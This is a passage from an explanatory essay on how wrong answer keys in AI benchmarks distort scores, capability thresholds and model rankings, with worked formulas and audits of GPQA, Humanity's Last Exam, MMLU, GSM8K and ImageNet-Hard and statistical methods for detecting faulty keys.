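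A builder's own estimate of its key's error rate is best treated as a minimum, unless the builder can show that its reviewers worked out the answers independently.

### GPQA, where experts made the key look worse than it was

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its answer key is public, but its builders tried to estimate the error rate in a way that could also be used for a secret key. They paid specialists to write the questions, then had two other specialists in the same field answer each one.

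The second group chose the reference answer only 65% of the time. The builders read the explanations and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had admitted to making a mistake. Discounting those cases raised the agreement to 74%, which lowered the share of questions that might be flawed from at most 35% to at most 26%.

One of the builders suggested in 2024 that 74% could serve as a ceiling for the full set of questions. A rising score would mean that models were getting better at science until they reached 74%, after which part of any gain would come from better predicting the question writers' mistakes.

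Most evaluators use a 198-question subset called GPQA Diamond. It includes a question only if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Its creator estimated that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions were sound, and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range.

The guess was a good one. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best model had reached 95.45% (189 of 198 questions) by September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Epoch estimates that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid, according to labindex, an online index of benchmarks. The 74% ceiling was for the full set, so high scores on Diamond don't refute it, but applying it to Diamond would have given an error rate about three times Epoch's estimate.

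Experts' disagreement with the key is a poor measure of its errors because experts get sound questions wrong. The specialists' accuracy on Diamond was only 81.3%, but under the selection rule every miss was a demonstrable mistake by the specialist, so none of them counts against the key.

The two benchmarks went wrong in opposite directions, and one equation covers both. Let *d* be the share of items that reviewers dispute, *s* the share of flawed items they dispute, and *f* the share of sound items they dispute by mistake. Then

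d = εs + (1 − ε)f

where ε here counts all flawed items. FrontierMath's reviewers had a low *s*, so *d* was far below ε. GPQA's specialists had a high *f*, so *d* was far above it. For example, if 8% of a set of questions are flawed, and specialists dispute all of those and a fifth of the rest, they will dispute 26% of the set. Builders usually publish *d* alone, and a reader who takes it for ε is assuming that the reviewers never miss a flaw and never make a mistake.

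### What a high score rules out

Model scores offer another way to limit ε. A model that gives the correct answer to an item with a wrong key gets no mark for it. Suppose a model scores S, and on flawed items it happens to match the key a share *m* of the time. It must lose at least ε(1 − m) of the marks, so

ε ≤ (1 − S) / (1 − m)

On FrontierMath, *m* should be close to zero because the answers are hard to guess. Fable 5's scores of 87% and 88% therefore suggest that at most 13% of the corrected problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12% in Tier 4, still have a flaw that makes a correct answer fail. The true rates are probably lower, because Fable 5 must have missed some sound problems. The argument works for Fable 5 because Anthropic has no access to the answers. However, Epoch used AI to find the errors, and the argument is weaker if that AI and Fable 5 tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the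 agreement between Fable 5 and the new key could then be shared error.

A high score limits the error rate only if the model hasn't seen the key. On GPQA Diamond, a model that guesses blindly on a question with no valid answer will match the key a quarter of the time. With *m* at 0.25, a score of 95.45% limits ε to about 6%. But GPQA's answers are public, and if a model had memorised the reference answers to nine in ten of the flawed questions, *m* would be 0.9 and the same score would be compatible with an error rate of 45%.

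A model that hasn't seen the key may still match its wrong answers more often than chance. In one GPQA physics question, the writer got a coefficient wrong, but a physicist or a good model can still tell which option the writer intended.

Another type of error, a test that accepts wrong answers, cannot be detected from scores. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a programming benchmark by olympiad medallists whose public tests let some incorrect programs pass. Lenient tests raise scores, so a high score is no evidence that the tests are sound.

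### Two answers that students proved wrong

American school testing faced a similar problem decades earlier. In 1979 New York passed a law that made testing companies release the questions and answers of college admissions tests after scoring them. Within three years students had proved two reference answers wrong on tests from the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test and its preliminary version, the PSAT.

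The PSAT question was about two pyramids, one with a square base and one with a triangular base, whose edges were all the same length. If you glue a triangular face of one exactly onto a triangular face of the other, how many faces does the new solid have? The key gave seven, which is the nine original faces minus the two that disappear in the join. In 1981 Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, showed that the answer is five. On each side of the join, a triangular face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a triangular face of the other, so each pair forms a single face. The angles between the faces at those edges are about 70.5° and 109.5°, which add up to 180°. The testing company raised about 240,000 scores.

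In the SAT question, from 1982, a small circle rolls around the outside of a circle with three times its radius, and students had to say how many times the small circle turns before it gets back to its starting point. The key gave three, the ratio of the circumferences. The correct answer is four, which wasn't among the options. If the small circle has radius *r*, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4*r*, a distance of 8π*r*, and a rolling circle turns once for every 2π*r* that its centre moves. Of the roughly 300,000 students who took the test, three wrote in to complain, and the company threw the question out.

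The obvious shortcut gives both reference answers, so a reviewer who took the same shortcut would have agreed with the key. Professionals wrote these tests, but it took outsiders with access to the key to find the mistakes. Very few of them did, even though hundreds of thousands of candidates had a personal stake in their scores.

### Making a starting estimate

Anyone given a score from a secret key can make a first estimate of ε, before negotiating access to the key, from the error rate of the most similar audited benchmark. In choosing a match, the type of item matters most, followed by how the builders produced it. Questions copied from old exams have different kinds of errors from questions that specialists invent, and the errors in coding tasks are mostly in their tests. The subject matters less, except in very specialised fields, where the rate can be several times the benchmark's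 average. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has started auditing other organisations' benchmarks and publishing the reviews, which should make close matches easier to find.

The estimate should then be a range from the lowest credible audited rate to the highest, because audits of the same benchmark can differ by a factor of two. If nobody outside the builder's team has read the key, the top of the range should go up by half. This rule comes from a single case. In October 2025, the closest audited match for FrontierMath was Humanity's Last Exam, with error rates from 15% to 29%. Raising the top by half gives a range of 15% to about 45%, which includes the 42% that Epoch later found. Epoch's working estimate had been 10%.

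The table applies the method to some common types of item. The coding figure comes from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit that estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Because the coding row relies on a single audit, it gives a range from half the audited rate to one and a half times it. The MMLU rates come from *Are We Done with MMLU?*.

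| Type of item | Closest audited benchmark | Audited rate | Starting range for a secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions copied from exams or textbooks | MMLU | 3.6% (key errors) to 6.5% (all flawed items) | 4% to 10% |
| Multiple-choice questions that two other experts answered independently | GPQA Diamond | Up to about 8% | Up to 12% |
| Original expert questions with short answers | Humanity's Last Exam and the first version of FrontierMath | 15% to 29%, and 42% | 15% to 45% |
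| Coding tasks with hidden tests | SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% | 15% to 45% |

Suppose a government tests a foreign model on 200 private short-answer chemistry questions written by its own specialists. The government says an internal review found errors in 4% of them. The closest match is Humanity's Last Exam, so the starting range for the error rate is 15% to 45%, or 30 to 90 bad questions. The 4% is only a minimum. If the government accepted questions without requiring that existing models get them wrong, the bottom of the range could reasonably be lower, because that requirement concentrates errors.

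A model's score can narrow the range further. If another developer's model scores 80% on the same questions, and that developer has certainly never seen the key, then at most about 20% of the questions can have a flaw that makes a correct answer fail. The range is then 15–20%. A score of 90% would put the limit at 10%, below the bottom of the range, which would mean that the key written by the government's specialists has a lower error rate than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 40% would give almost no information, because a model can score that low on a perfect key.

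## Calculating what wrong keys do to scores, thresholds and rankings

We can convert a range for ε, the key's error rate, into a range for the model's true accuracy, which is the score it would get if every reference answer were right. To do this, we also need some idea of how often the model makes the same mistakes as the key.

### From true accuracy to measured score

Call the true accuracy *a*. On the items with a correct reference answer, a share 1 − ε of the benchmark, the model earns a mark a share *a* of the time. On the rest it earns a mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which happens a share *m* of the time. The measured score S is therefore

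S = (1 − ε)a + εm

When the answers are short and hard to guess, *m* is close to zero and S is simply (1 − ε)a. Multiple-choice questions make it easier to match a wrong key by accident. Suppose a question has four options and the key lists a wrong one. The model picks the right option a share *a* of the time and gets nothing for it. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, it picks the one in the key (1 − a)/3 of the time. Putting that in place of *m* gives

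S = (1 − 4ε/3)a + ε/3

When a fraction ε of the keys is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − ε, which is the ceiling for any model that hasn't seen the key. A model that guesses blindly among four options still scores 25%. Wrong keys therefore multiply the gap between any two models by 1 − 4ε/3. With two options the factor is 1 − 2ε, and with short answers it is about 1 − ε.

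To get from a measured score back to the true accuracy on a four-option test, we rearrange the formula:

a = (S − ε/3) / (1 − 4ε/3)

The table applies these formulas to a model that scores 70%.

| Error rate ε | Highest possible score | What a true 10-point gap shrinks to (four options) | True accuracy behind a score of 70% (four options) | True accuracy behind a score of 70% (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
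| 0% | 100% | 10 points | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 9.3 points | 73% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 8.7 points | 77% | 78% |
| 15% | 85% | 8 points | 81% | 82% |
| 20% | 80% | 7.3 points | 86% | 88% |
| 30% | 70% | 6 points | 100% | 100% |

### One score, two verdicts

Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model with a true accuracy of 80% or more on a test of dangerous biology, and a foreign model scores 70% on its secret four-option test. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the model's true accuracy is about 73% and the rule doesn't apply. If 30% are wrong, its true accuracy is 100%, and it lost marks only because of the key. The rule starts to apply at an error rate of about 14%.

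Whether the key's error rate is above or below 14% depends a lot on how the government made the test. If it copied the questions from exams, a reasonable starting range for ε is 4% to 10%, which puts the true accuracy between 73% and 77%. If its specialists wrote original short-answer questions, the range starts at 15%, which puts the true accuracy at 82% or more. So a model that scored 70% would avoid the safeguards on the first test but trigger them on the second.

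A conventional margin of error measures only the chance variation in which questions ended up in the test, so it leaves out the effect of wrong keys. For a score of 70% on 300 items, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or about 5 points either way. It falls to 1.6 points with 3,000 items and 0.5 with 30,000. The effect of wrong keys doesn't shrink, because the same writers working in the same way will make mistakes in the new items at the same rate. If 30% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered all 30,000 items correctly would score 70%, with a margin of error of only 0.5 points.

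Correcting the score also widens the margin of error, even for an evaluator who knows ε exactly. The correction divides by 1 − 4ε/3, so at an error rate of 30%, a 5-point margin on the measured score becomes about 8.3 points on the true accuracy. Adding items does narrow this margin.

### Which way the error points

Subtracting *a* from both sides of the first formula gives

S − a = ε(m − a)

Key errors lower a score when *a* is larger than *m*, meaning the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer in the key. On a four-option test with evenly spread mistakes, this holds for every model that does better than guessing. Better models lose more points. If 15% of the key's answers are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 40% loses 3 points, and one with 95% loses 14.

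Wrong keys are a problem for limits on dangerous abilities because they lower the scores of the most capable models the most, and those are the models the limits exist to catch. By contrast, if a test of minimum competence requires a medical chatbot to score at least 80% before hospitals may use it, wrong keys will keep some good chatbots out, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous.

A measured score can be too high only when *m* is high or the grading is too generous. A model trained on the key will repeat its wrong answers. A tempting shortcut can also lead a model and the question's author to the same mistake, as with the SAT question about the rolling circle. Lenient tests for computer code raise scores too. An evaluator who has ruled these out can treat a measured score as a low estimate.

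A government can allow for key errors by lowering the score that triggers its safeguards. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 73% on a four-option test with a 10% error rate, so a government that thinks ε could be as high as 10% can apply its safeguards from 73%, or from about 68% to allow for sampling error on 300 items as well. If the key turns out to be perfect, a 73% trigger will also apply safeguards to models whose true accuracy is only 73%, which may be acceptable for dangerous abilities. If ε could be 30%, however, the trigger would have to drop to 58%, and the test would hardly distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

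### How the formula does on a corrected exam

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on the items with wrong keys as on the others. This can be tested on Humanity's Last Exam, because Zhai and colleagues reviewed and repaired its items and ran the same models on the original and corrected versions. The table gives the models' scores on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the questions where the team changed the question or the answer, about 26% of the total.

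| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain (points) | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.8 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 33.4% | 43.3% | 9.9 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Alibaba) | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 14.2% | 48.5% |
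| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every score rose by 8 to 12 points, as the formula predicts, and no model overtook another. The formula also predicts that the better models will gain the most, but they gained the least. Part of the reason is that *m* was well above zero. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had matched the faulty original key on about a fifth of the changed questions, so they had less to gain from the repairs.

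Putting each model's own *m* into the formula gives an estimate of its true accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro the estimate is 47.9%, close to the 48.2% it scored on the corrected exam. For Grok 4.1 it is 24.1%, which is five points too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is also too low. Both of these models did far better on the corrected questions than on the rest of the exam. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the corrected questions right and about 24% of the others.

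This probably happened because a question was accepted only if leading AI models failed it, which let in easy questions whose keys were wrong. Once the keys were corrected, weaker models could answer many of these questions too. The reviewers' method may also have contributed, since they used repeated AI answers as part of the evidence for their rulings, which would favour changes that make models look right.

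Under the formula, correcting a key should widen the gaps between models' scores, but some gaps narrowed because the errors were unevenly spread. The gap between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowed from 5.1 points to 1.8, while the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 widened from 5.0 points to 7.4.

These figures are slightly uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. Qwen's gain is 8.9 points in the text but 8.2 in the table, and DeepSeek's is 10.8 in the text but 11.5 in the table. With the text's figures, the gap between the two models narrows only to 3.2 points. Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 also have identical original scores in both columns, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Alibaba, the company behind the review, makes the Qwen models, but Qwen's gain was smaller than most in the table and about average in the text.

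Wrong keys distort calibration error as well as accuracy. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam state how confident they are in each answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their actual success rate. A model that gives a correct answer with 95% confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, and the other models improved as well. The original results made the models look much worse at judging their own knowledge than they are.

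### The case that rankings survive

In the four-option formula, errors in the key shrink the gap between two models but don't reverse it unless more than three quarters of the key is wrong. The better model should therefore still score higher, given enough items to distinguish the smaller gap from chance. At an error rate of 15%, the gap shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the test needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect it. Adding items helps rank the models, but it doesn't correct the error that a wrong key causes at a threshold.

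In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) consider questions with two possible answers, where people supply the reference answers and each person is right with a probability *q* greater than one half. The expected measured gap between two models is then 2q − 1 times the true gap, which is the same as the factor 1 − 2ε. An evaluator who can afford 3,000 labels could have one person label each of 3,000 questions, or have three people label each of 1,000 questions and take the majority answer. Most benchmark builders who collect several labels per question use the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label per question is better at identifying the stronger model, and a computer search over nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception.

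Simple arithmetic explains most of the result. Tripling the number of questions makes a gap √3, or about 1.73, times as large relative to chance variation. Taking the majority of three labels, each correct with probability q, multiplies the gap itself by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.32 for labels that are 80% accurate and never more than 1.5.

Moritz Hardt has since written a book about benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks are mainly good for ranking models. Image models rank in roughly the same order on other datasets as they do on ImageNet. Researchers even built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in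 size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, and retrained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch. The order was the same. Accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

The theorem has conditions, though, and a secret key can break several of them. The items must be independent of each other, each label must be more likely right than wrong, and the errors must not favour the weaker model. In terms of the first formula, suppose model A is truly better than model B. B will nevertheless come out ahead, on average, if

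ε(m_B − m_A) > (1 − ε)(a_A − a_B)

Suppose model A has 80% true accuracy, model B has 75%, and 10% of the reference answers are wrong. A matches the wrong answers 5% of the time, and B, which trained on a leaked copy of the key, matches them 90% of the time. A then scores 72.5% and B scores 76.5%. Dorner and Hardt give the same kind of case, a weaker model that trained on part of the test, as a reason the condition can fail.

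The theorem assumes that unlabelled questions are cheap, which is true of photographs but not of original questions by specialists. Suppose a question costs $500 to write and $100 to have a second specialist check, and checking cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. Skipping the checks buys 20% more questions, which makes the gap between two models about 1.1 times larger relative to sampling noise. Checking makes the gap itself about 1.27 times larger on a four-option test. For a small secret test written by experts, checking is probably the better use of the money, even if the evaluator only wants a ranking.

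Hardt himself doubts that the stability of older benchmark rankings extends to language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model trained on, so a weaker model may have seen more material like the test. Many language benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

### What happened to rankings when auditors fixed the items

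The ranking evidence is mixed. Models kept the same order on Humanity's Last Exam despite a large change in scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found much the same for ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model, CLIP, couldn't classify. It also showed that selecting images models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels. About 11% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, but the share is 61% among the images that all of 66 models got wrong. In the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 32% of images have no correct label among the accepted answers.

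Guo rescored 103 models on a sample of 598 ImageNet-Hard images, using two AI models to find the mislabelled ones and suggest better answers. The best model's score rose from 42.5% to 53.0%. This lenient method could only raise scores, because it added new accepted answers but kept the wrong ones. For the ImageNet half, where people had relabelled the images, Guo also tried a strict method that accepted only objects that were in the picture. The best model there rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained marks on 26% of the images it had got "wrong", but lost marks on 13% of those it had got "right", because it had been matching wrong labels. Here *m* was large enough to cancel nearly all of the expected loss, so it can't be assumed to be always close to zero.

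The rankings changed less than the scores. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.90 for the sample and 0.93 under strict scoring. A tau of 0.90 means the two rankings put about 95% of model pairs in the same order. Under strict scoring, models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

One comparison between kinds of model did reverse. Guo compared the ImageNet-Hard scores of 22 models trained on image–text pairs with the scores predicted from their ordinary ImageNet results. The models fell 3.7 points short of the prediction with the original answers and beat it by 2.1 with the corrected ones. One possible reason, which Guo hasn't tested, is that CLIP is an image–text model, so a benchmark made from CLIP's failures may be hardest for similar models. On the half with human corrections, the shortfall only shrank from 12.5 points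 to 8.4, so the move from below the prediction to above it depends on the AI-made corrections.

Faulty questions can change how models rank even when the reference answers are right. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exam questions, such as avoiding vague wording and having only one correct option. The study then dropped every item that broke two or more rules and ranked ten models again. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of items at random changed the order less. Removing questions that had appeared online, or that models could answer from the options alone, didn't change the order at all. The models that swapped places had started less than two points apart, and the four weakest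 models kept their positions.

The largest change in rank comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Truong, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third-lowest among the tested models before the benchmark was revised and second-highest afterwards. The paper puts the share of invalid questions at about 5%, but the labels it uses mark 88 of 997 as invalid, which is nearly 9%. Either share is far too small to cause such a jump by lowering every model's score in proportion.

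Two features of GSM8K probably explain it. Leading models get nearly all of the problems right, so a few marks can separate the top of the table from the bottom, and a grading fault can penalise one model's way of writing answers without affecting the others. Stanford AI Lab reports that reviewers found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid. The grader had mishandled the answer in 28 of them, and only one had a wrong reference answer. The GSM8K case is therefore better evidence about graders than about keys, but anyone who relies on a secret test is exposed to both kinds of error.

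Northcutt and colleagues found that wrong labels can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the larger model VGG-19 beat the smaller VGG-11 on the original labels, but on corrected labels VGG-11 could come out ahead if the test contained a larger share of originally mislabelled pictures. A larger model probably learns more of the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and scores higher by repeating them when the same kind of annotator labels the test.

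A government that can't estimate ε precisely may therefore do better to set its threshold relative to a reference model whose abilities it already knows from other tests. It could run that model on the same secret items and apply its safeguards to any model that scores at least as high. Wrong keys would lower both scores, so this should be safer than a fixed limit of 80%, as long as neither model has trained on the key and the government didn't use either of them to select the questions. The government would still need to set the threshold several points below the reference score, because correcting the key can reverse small gaps, and with only 300 items such gaps can also arise by chance.

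## Finding suspect keys from the pattern of models' answers

An evaluator who can't show a key to outsiders can still look for errors in it by putting the same questions to many models. Strong models earn the mark more often than weak ones on a sound item, but the pattern usually reverses when the reference answer is wrong, because the models most likely to know the right answer are also the most likely to lose the mark. On the net-exports item in MMLU, for example, a weak model that guesses among the four options will match the faulty key a quarter of the time, while a strong model that understands GDP will hardly ever match it.

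Someone could find suspect keys using only a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item that shows whether the grader marked each answer right or wrong. Any evaluator who has tested a few dozen models already has one. This helps when the key must stay secret, because a program can search the matrix for suspicious columns without showing anyone the questions.

### Twelve models against the key

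The simplest search is a consensus screen, which flags an item when many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Yue and Vance ran a strict version on MMLU, flagging an item only if all 12 of their models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. EconoTimes reports that this happened on 69 of 5,406 items. The researchers could settle 63 of the disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was correct in 61. Of the other two items, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that matched neither the models' answer nor the key.

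The screen's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly wrong, is at least 91%, even if the key turns out to be right in all six open disputes.

When every model fails a question, the key is more suspect if they all chose the same option. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 failed 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions, but in most of those cases the key was right and the question was too hard for the models. If the models guessed at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one should attract only about 23% of them. But on one question all 37 chose the same "wrong" option, and on six more, 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

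The strict rule's weakness is its recall, the share of wrong keys it flags. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 keys that *Are We Done with MMLU?* had already corrected, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of those (40%). If each of 12 models independently gave the right answer to a wrongly keyed item 93% of the time, all 12 would agree on it only 42% of the time. Flagging an item when at least ten agree would raise that to 95%, but it would also produce more false alarms. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a looser rule of this kind on medical questions. Among the questions that all 12 of their main models missed, they flagged those on which at least eight models had agreed on one answer, then read the flagged questions to look for patterns. Real models often disagree with each other. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that even models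 with similar scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA disagree about individual questions.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share has tags.

In this case the human reviewers made the first catch, 85 wrong keys. The 12 models made the second, 63 wrong keys, of which 34 were among the reviewers' 85. Since the models caught 40% of the errors that the reviewers had found, they may have caught about 40% of all the errors. If 63 errors are 40% of the total, the total is

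85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158

The estimated total of about 158 errors is 2.9% of the 5,406 items. The reviewers and the models together found 114 different errors, so about 44 would still be in the key. Because the reviewers and the models found few of the same errors, chance alone could move the estimate by about 28 in either direction.

The calculation requires both searches to have covered the same items. They seem to have done so, because the reviewers had read 5,700 MMLU questions and EconoTimes describes the 85 corrections as part of the same comparison as the 5,406 items. The calculation also requires the searches to be independent, which they probably were not. Some errors, such as a virology key shifted by one letter, are easy for anyone to see, so both searches will tend to find them, while others are hard for everyone. Suppose a benchmark has 100 plain errors and 200 subtle ones, and each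 search catches 70% of the plain errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each search finds 90 errors, and they have 51 in common. The formula gives 90 × 90 / 51, or about 159, when the true number is 300.

Mistakes by the reviewers would instead make the estimate too high. If 15 of their 85 corrections were wrong, there would be no reason to expect the models to disagree with the original keys to those questions, and the estimate would fall to about 130. But the reviewers probably got few corrections wrong, because MMLU's questions have short textbook answers and the reviewers looked for sources. The bias from errors that fool both people and models is probably larger, since those errors are missing from both catches. The shortcut in the SAT question about the rolling circle could produce such an error.

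### Fitting a curve to each item

A unanimity rule ignores how strong each model is. It misses an item that 11 strong models fail and one weak model passes, though that pattern looks suspicious. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), from the AI company Writer, uses every model's result on an item. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams, where item response theory estimates candidates' abilities and questions' difficulties together.

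The study tested 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 on 20,986 items from seven public benchmarks. Three are factual: GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems). The other four ask which of two or more replies to a prompt is best, and developers use them to test models that judge other models' work.

Their curve gives the probability P that a model matches the key on an item:

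P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The other four numbers describe the item. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway up, and the discrimination a controls how steep it is. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. A sound item has a ceiling near 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always get it right, but the ceiling should be near 0 if the reference answer is wrong.

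The table shows the two cases for a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Model's ability θ | Chance of matching the key if the ceiling is 1 | Chance of matching the key if the ceiling is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 26% | 25% |
| 0 (average) | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 0.4% |

Weak models' answers give almost no information about whether a key is right, since they match it about a quarter of the time either way. Strong models' answers are more useful because they match a correct key more often than a wrong one.

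Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items that they trusted because better models had clearly done better on them. They then held these estimates fixed, which stops a batch of wrong keys from making the good models look bad.

Once the models' abilities were settled, they tried fitting all four numbers to every item and looking for low ceilings. This worked fairly well but had two problems. Most items got a ceiling of almost exactly 1 or exactly 0, so they couldn't be ranked, and the fitting program sometimes got stuck on a poor solution. For one wrongly keyed item it gave a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models plainly did worse.

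So they fitted each item twice. One fit holds the ceiling at 1 and finds the best values for a, b and c, and the other does the same with the ceiling at 0. For each fit they calculated the likelihood, the probability that the fitted curve gives to the marks that the models actually received. The score for the item is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, averaged over the models:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

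A positive score means that the wrong-key curve explains the marks better. For example, suppose that of the three models in the table, only the weak one earned the mark, and that a, b and c stay the same. The curve with a ceiling of 1 gives this result a probability of 0.26 × 0.375 × 0.013, or about 0.13%. The curve with a ceiling of 0 gives it about 21%, which is roughly 160 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 160 is about 5.1, so the average over the three models is about 1.7.

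Scores on real items are much smaller, typically between 0.1 and 0.4 for the clear cases. But each score is an average over 114 models, so if the models answered independently, a score of 0.1 would make the wrong-key curve about 90,000 times as likely as the other curve. The models don't answer independently, so the evidence is weaker than that.

### How far to trust the flags

Land and Bikel found positive scores for 874 items, about 5% of those they fitted. Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong keys. When they ranked items by a much simpler measure, how often the ten strongest models missed the reference answer, 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys. Counting disagreements among all the models did clearly worse than the curves, at 73.5%.

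Some of the errors had spread to other benchmarks. One item asks for the length of the curved path of prey that a hawk drops from 180 metres. The answer in the original calculus problem was 209.1 metres, but when the builders of MMLU-Pro turned it into a ten-option question, the key ended up as 198.7. JudgeBench then copied the item with the wrong key. A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, as if one of them ate only one apple a day, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.

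The 95% figure depends on the judgment of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Land and Bikel used to decide which keys were wrong because 20,000 items were too many to check by hand. GPT-5.4 read arguments from other strong models for and against each reference answer and then ruled. A flag counts as correct when GPT-5.4 agrees with it, so a mistake that strong models share could produce both the flag and the ruling. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, which shows that its own answers weren't causing the flags, but the remaining models may well make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel also read all the items with a score above 0.05, except those from GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 was usually right but sometimes defended a key when it would have been fairer to accept both answers.

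The 95% also leaves out the items that GPT-5.4 classed as subjective, where either answer would do. An evaluator would probably want to know about these too, because they have no single right key. If they count as faults, the method found about 710 faults (81% of the 874 flagged items) and missed about 550 (about 3% of the much larger unflagged group). Its recall is then a little over half. That is better than the 40% for unanimous opposition on MMLU, though the two figures come from different benchmarks and different kinds of reviewer.

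Land and Bikel set aside the items on which all the general-purpose models gave the same answer, because a rising or falling curve can't be fitted to identical results. On 27 of those items, the shared answer differed from the key. They read each one and judged 22 keys wrong and the other five subjective.

The flagged items can also help show whether a model has seen the key, because a model that hasn't should seldom match its wrong answers. On the benchmarks that compare replies, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores replies for use in training, matched 78% of the wrong keys, while similar models matched 38%. Skywork trained it on about 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may have included the benchmark items, or may have tuned it too closely to the public benchmarks. The match rates alone can't separate these explanations. Land and Bikel call the result a reason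 to look at the training data, which Skywork hasn't released. *Are We Done with MMLU?* also found models that matched the key on faulty items, and suggests memorisation as an explanation.

The same check could show that a secret key has leaked. If a tested model matches the key's wrong answers much more often than other models of similar ability, the evaluator should ask how its developer got the key. The evaluator has to find the wrong answers first.

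### Correlations instead of curves

Truong's team at Stanford, whose work on GSM8K showed how far a model's rank can move after a revision, uses simpler statistics on the same kind of table. The team assumes, as nearly all benchmark builders do, that a model's total score summarises its ability. If the total contains all the information about ability, then ability must be a single number, and the chance of passing an item must rise with it. The resulting formula, the Rasch model, gives that chance as σ(θ − z), where θ is ability and z is the item's difficulty. This is Land and Bikel's curve with the floor at 0, the ceiling at 1 and the same steepness for every item.

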